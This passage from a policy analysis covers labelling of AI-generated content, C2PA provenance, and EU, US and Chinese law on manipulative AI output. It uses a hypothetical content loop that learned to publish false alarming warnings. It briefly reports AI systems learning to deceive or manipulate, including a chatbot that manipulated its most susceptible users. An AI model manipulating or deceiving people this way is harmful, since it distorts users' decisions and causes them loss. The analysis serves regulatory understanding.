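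Labels might do more by reducing sharing. If each viewer passes a post on to an average of 0.9 new viewers, each initial viewer leads to a total audience of 10, because 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Lowering the average to 0.8 halves the total to 5. These numbers are invented, and people's stated willingness to share may not match what they actually share.

Some posts also spread well despite looking artificial. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) compared two sets of 50 posts that people thought were very likely AI-made. Willingness to share averaged 0.65 in one set and 0.05 in the other. The researchers chose the sets for that difference, so it shows only how widely such posts vary. A content loop on a platform that labels AI-made posts would tend to keep the kind of post that people share anyway.

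Labels can also mislead. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* warns that people may confuse the authenticity of a picture with the truth of the claim beside it, and so disbelieve true information. The Debrief reports a study of science posts in which labels made misinformation more credible and correct information less so. Incomplete labelling can mislead too. If half the videos in a feed are AI-generated and labels reach 60 per cent of them, 20 of every 70 unlabelled videos are still AI-generated. A viewer who assumes that unlabelled videos are authentic will be wrong about those 20.

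*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels that explain how content was made from labels that address its potential harm. Software can apply the first kind automatically if the file's origin is known. The second kind requires a judgement about each item, which is a lot of work when a loop makes hundreds.

A provenance record is attached to a file and describes its origin. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include technology and media companies. Software that makes or edits a file adds a cryptographically signed manifest, which contains a digital fingerprint of the content and can list the tool used and the changes made. Other software can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature to detect whether anyone has since altered the content or the manifest.

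A valid manifest doesn't show that the narration is true, and a missing one shows very little, because many tools never add one and some services drop it when they process an upload. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for providers to add several layers of machine-readable marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). These marks indicate a file's artificial origin. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* notes that the marking shouldn't involve processing information about the file's creator, so it would be little help in finding accounts run by the same operator.

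Labels and manifests don't normally record why the operator chose an item. A generated video that an operator chose over 99 others because it frightened people can carry the same mark as one that somebody made for a friend.

### Which laws apply

| Law | In force | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a), on harmful manipulation | Since 2 February 2025, with penalties since 2 August 2025 | Providers and professional users of AI systems |
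| EU AI Act, Article 50, on transparency | Since 2 August 2026; since 2 December 2026 for marking by generators already on the market | Providers and professional users of AI systems |
| EU Digital Services Act, on systemic risk | Since August 2023 for the first platforms | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, on deceptive practices | Since 1938 | Most businesses |
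| China's labelling measures | Since 1 September 2025 | AI services, platforms and people who post |

### A manipulative tactic that nobody chose

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if they distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Suppose the gardening channel's loop has settled on warnings about danger to pets, and viewers have thrown away safe fertiliser because of them. The operator sells a course and has never read the stored instruction. The Act still covers the operator as a professional user of the system, which it calls a "deployer".

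The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat a technique as "purposefully" manipulative if it objectively aims to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, even if no human intended this. This covers a system that learns to manipulate people because it can exploit human feedback, and one that learns to deceive because deception improves its performance.

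They exempt incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions, and they treat accidental false statements by generative models leniently. That could excuse the first fertiliser title but probably not the tenth. The loop's log would show when the warning became the default and which figures led to the change.

The operator could reply that the Commission wants the ban interpreted narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. On a narrow reading, the loop is meant only to attract clicks, and alarm is a by-product. But the loop would drop the warnings if they stopped attracting clicks, so alarm is part of how it attracts them. The word "purposefully" may also apply only to manipulation. The Commission lists deceptive techniques separately, and a false claim about fertiliser could count as deceptive even if it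 served no purpose. The Guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

The distortion of behaviour can be either the system's "objective, or the effect" of its techniques. According to the Commission, the objective may be implicit and may belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself. The effect requires no intent. The distortion must substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. It's doubtful whether a click alone qualifies, but throwing away fertiliser because of a false warning fits fairly well.

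When assessing manipulation, authorities normally consider the average member of the affected group. By that standard, they could miss a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which manipulated only the most susceptible 2 per cent of its users. The Commission therefore allows them to consider specific individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised.

The case against the gardening channel probably fails because the harm is too small. Each viewer has lost a few euros. The number of people affected counts, but the Commission also requires the effect on individuals to be significant, so a million small losses may not be enough. If the loop had instead learned to tell people with diabetes to stop taking insulin, the harm would clearly be serious, and an operator with no check on medical claims would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

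The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the threshold is high and partly subjective, even though the ban requires no intent. It also calls supervision "highly fragmented and decentralized". EU consumer law may be more useful here because it has no threshold of significant harm. Its test is whether a commercial practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision about a transaction. If the alarming videos sell the course, that law could apply where Article 5 doesn't.

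### Disclosure duties in Europe

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generators to mark their output in machine-readable form. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that such text is exempt if it has had substantive human review and a person takes editorial responsibility. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), written about the draft guidelines, adds that having someone "check" the text is not enough. The deployer of an unattended loop that publishes news must therefore label its articles, and probably still must if a reviewer only glances at 300 of them a day.

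The labelling exemption is most generous for text, which may be where AI persuasion is most effective. Tech Policy Press' *A policy playbook to inoculate the public against AI text falsehoods* reports a review of 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants, which found that the immediate persuasive risk from generative AI comes from text rather than images. A properly edited article needs no label, even if a loop selected its argument from hundreds of versions for its effect on readers.

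In automated advertising, it can be unclear who the deployer is. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define authority over a system as being responsible for deciding whether and how to use it, even without technical control. A company that only commissions an advertisement, with no say in how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. An advertiser who switches on a platform's generator and accepts every default falls somewhere between these two cases. Platforms that only host other people's content are not deployers, though the Commission encourages them to preserve the marks.

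The Digital Services Act fills part of this gap. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks from their services, including risks from automated exploitation by others and from the recommenders and advertising systems that decide who sees a loop's output. Platforms write these assessments themselves, but the Act also requires independent audits. Comparing a platform's normal ranking with an unoptimised control would give auditors firmer evidence than the platform's own description.

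### The United States and China

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a business whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the business meant to deceive. If the gardening channel sold pet-safe fertiliser, a false warning about other brands would be ordinary deceptive advertising, even if a model wrote it. If the channel's only income was a share of advertising revenue, its videos would look more like journalism, and the case would be harder to make.

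Since October 2024 a federal rule has also banned fake consumer reviews, including AI-generated ones, and the knowing sale or purchase of fake followers and views for commercial purposes. Political campaigns mostly fall outside these laws, and the First Amendment protects much false political speech. California restricts undisclosed bots that try to sell goods or influence votes, but its law requires an intent to mislead, so it might not cover a tactic that a loop found by itself.

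China's rules cover more of the chain. AI services must add visible or audible labels to many kinds of generated content and hidden labels to the file's metadata. People who post such content must declare it, and platforms must check the metadata and label what they detect or suspect. Separate rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid designs that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. These come closer to regulating what a system optimises than any labelling duty does.

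### Small creators, free speech and foreign operators

Rules against mass production can harm people who make everything themselves. Constantin reports that some creators who never appear on camera say they lost out in YouTube's campaign against AI slop. Even a fairly accurate detector can cause this kind of harm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 channels are slop, and software flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the others. It will flag 45 channels correctly and about 48 wrongly. A platform that acted on these flags without human review would punish more honest channels than slop channels.

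Small creators also face legal uncertainty. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* (2026) notes that the law doesn't specify how it applies to individuals who use someone else's AI tool. The Commission's guidelines exempt purely personal, non-professional use, but many creators earn a little money and may not qualify. One reply is that duties attached to each post fall mainly on those who publish most. A ten-minute check per post takes a weekly creator ten minutes a week, while an account that posts 70 times a day would need almost 12 hours a day.

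A more basic objection is that governments and platforms shouldn't penalise lawful speech because of how someone made it or how well it spreads. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* (2026) points out that Article 50 requires transparency about AI rather than restricting it. That answers the charge of censorship, but labels can still penalise lawful speech, since Altay and Gilardi found that they make people doubt true headlines too. Payment rules raise a similar concern because YouTube decides which emotional stories are manipulative. Most videos it judges manipulative stay online but may become unprofitable.

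Rules are hardest to enforce against operators abroad. Article 50 applies to deployers outside the EU who foresee that people in the EU will see the output, and the Commission includes those who post deepfakes on the open internet. But a regulator may be unable to collect a fine from an anonymous operator in another country. It can still act against the large platforms that distribute and pay for the content, and foreign content farms depend on those payments. State-backed campaigns don't, so a platform's main remaining option against them is to show their content to fewer people.
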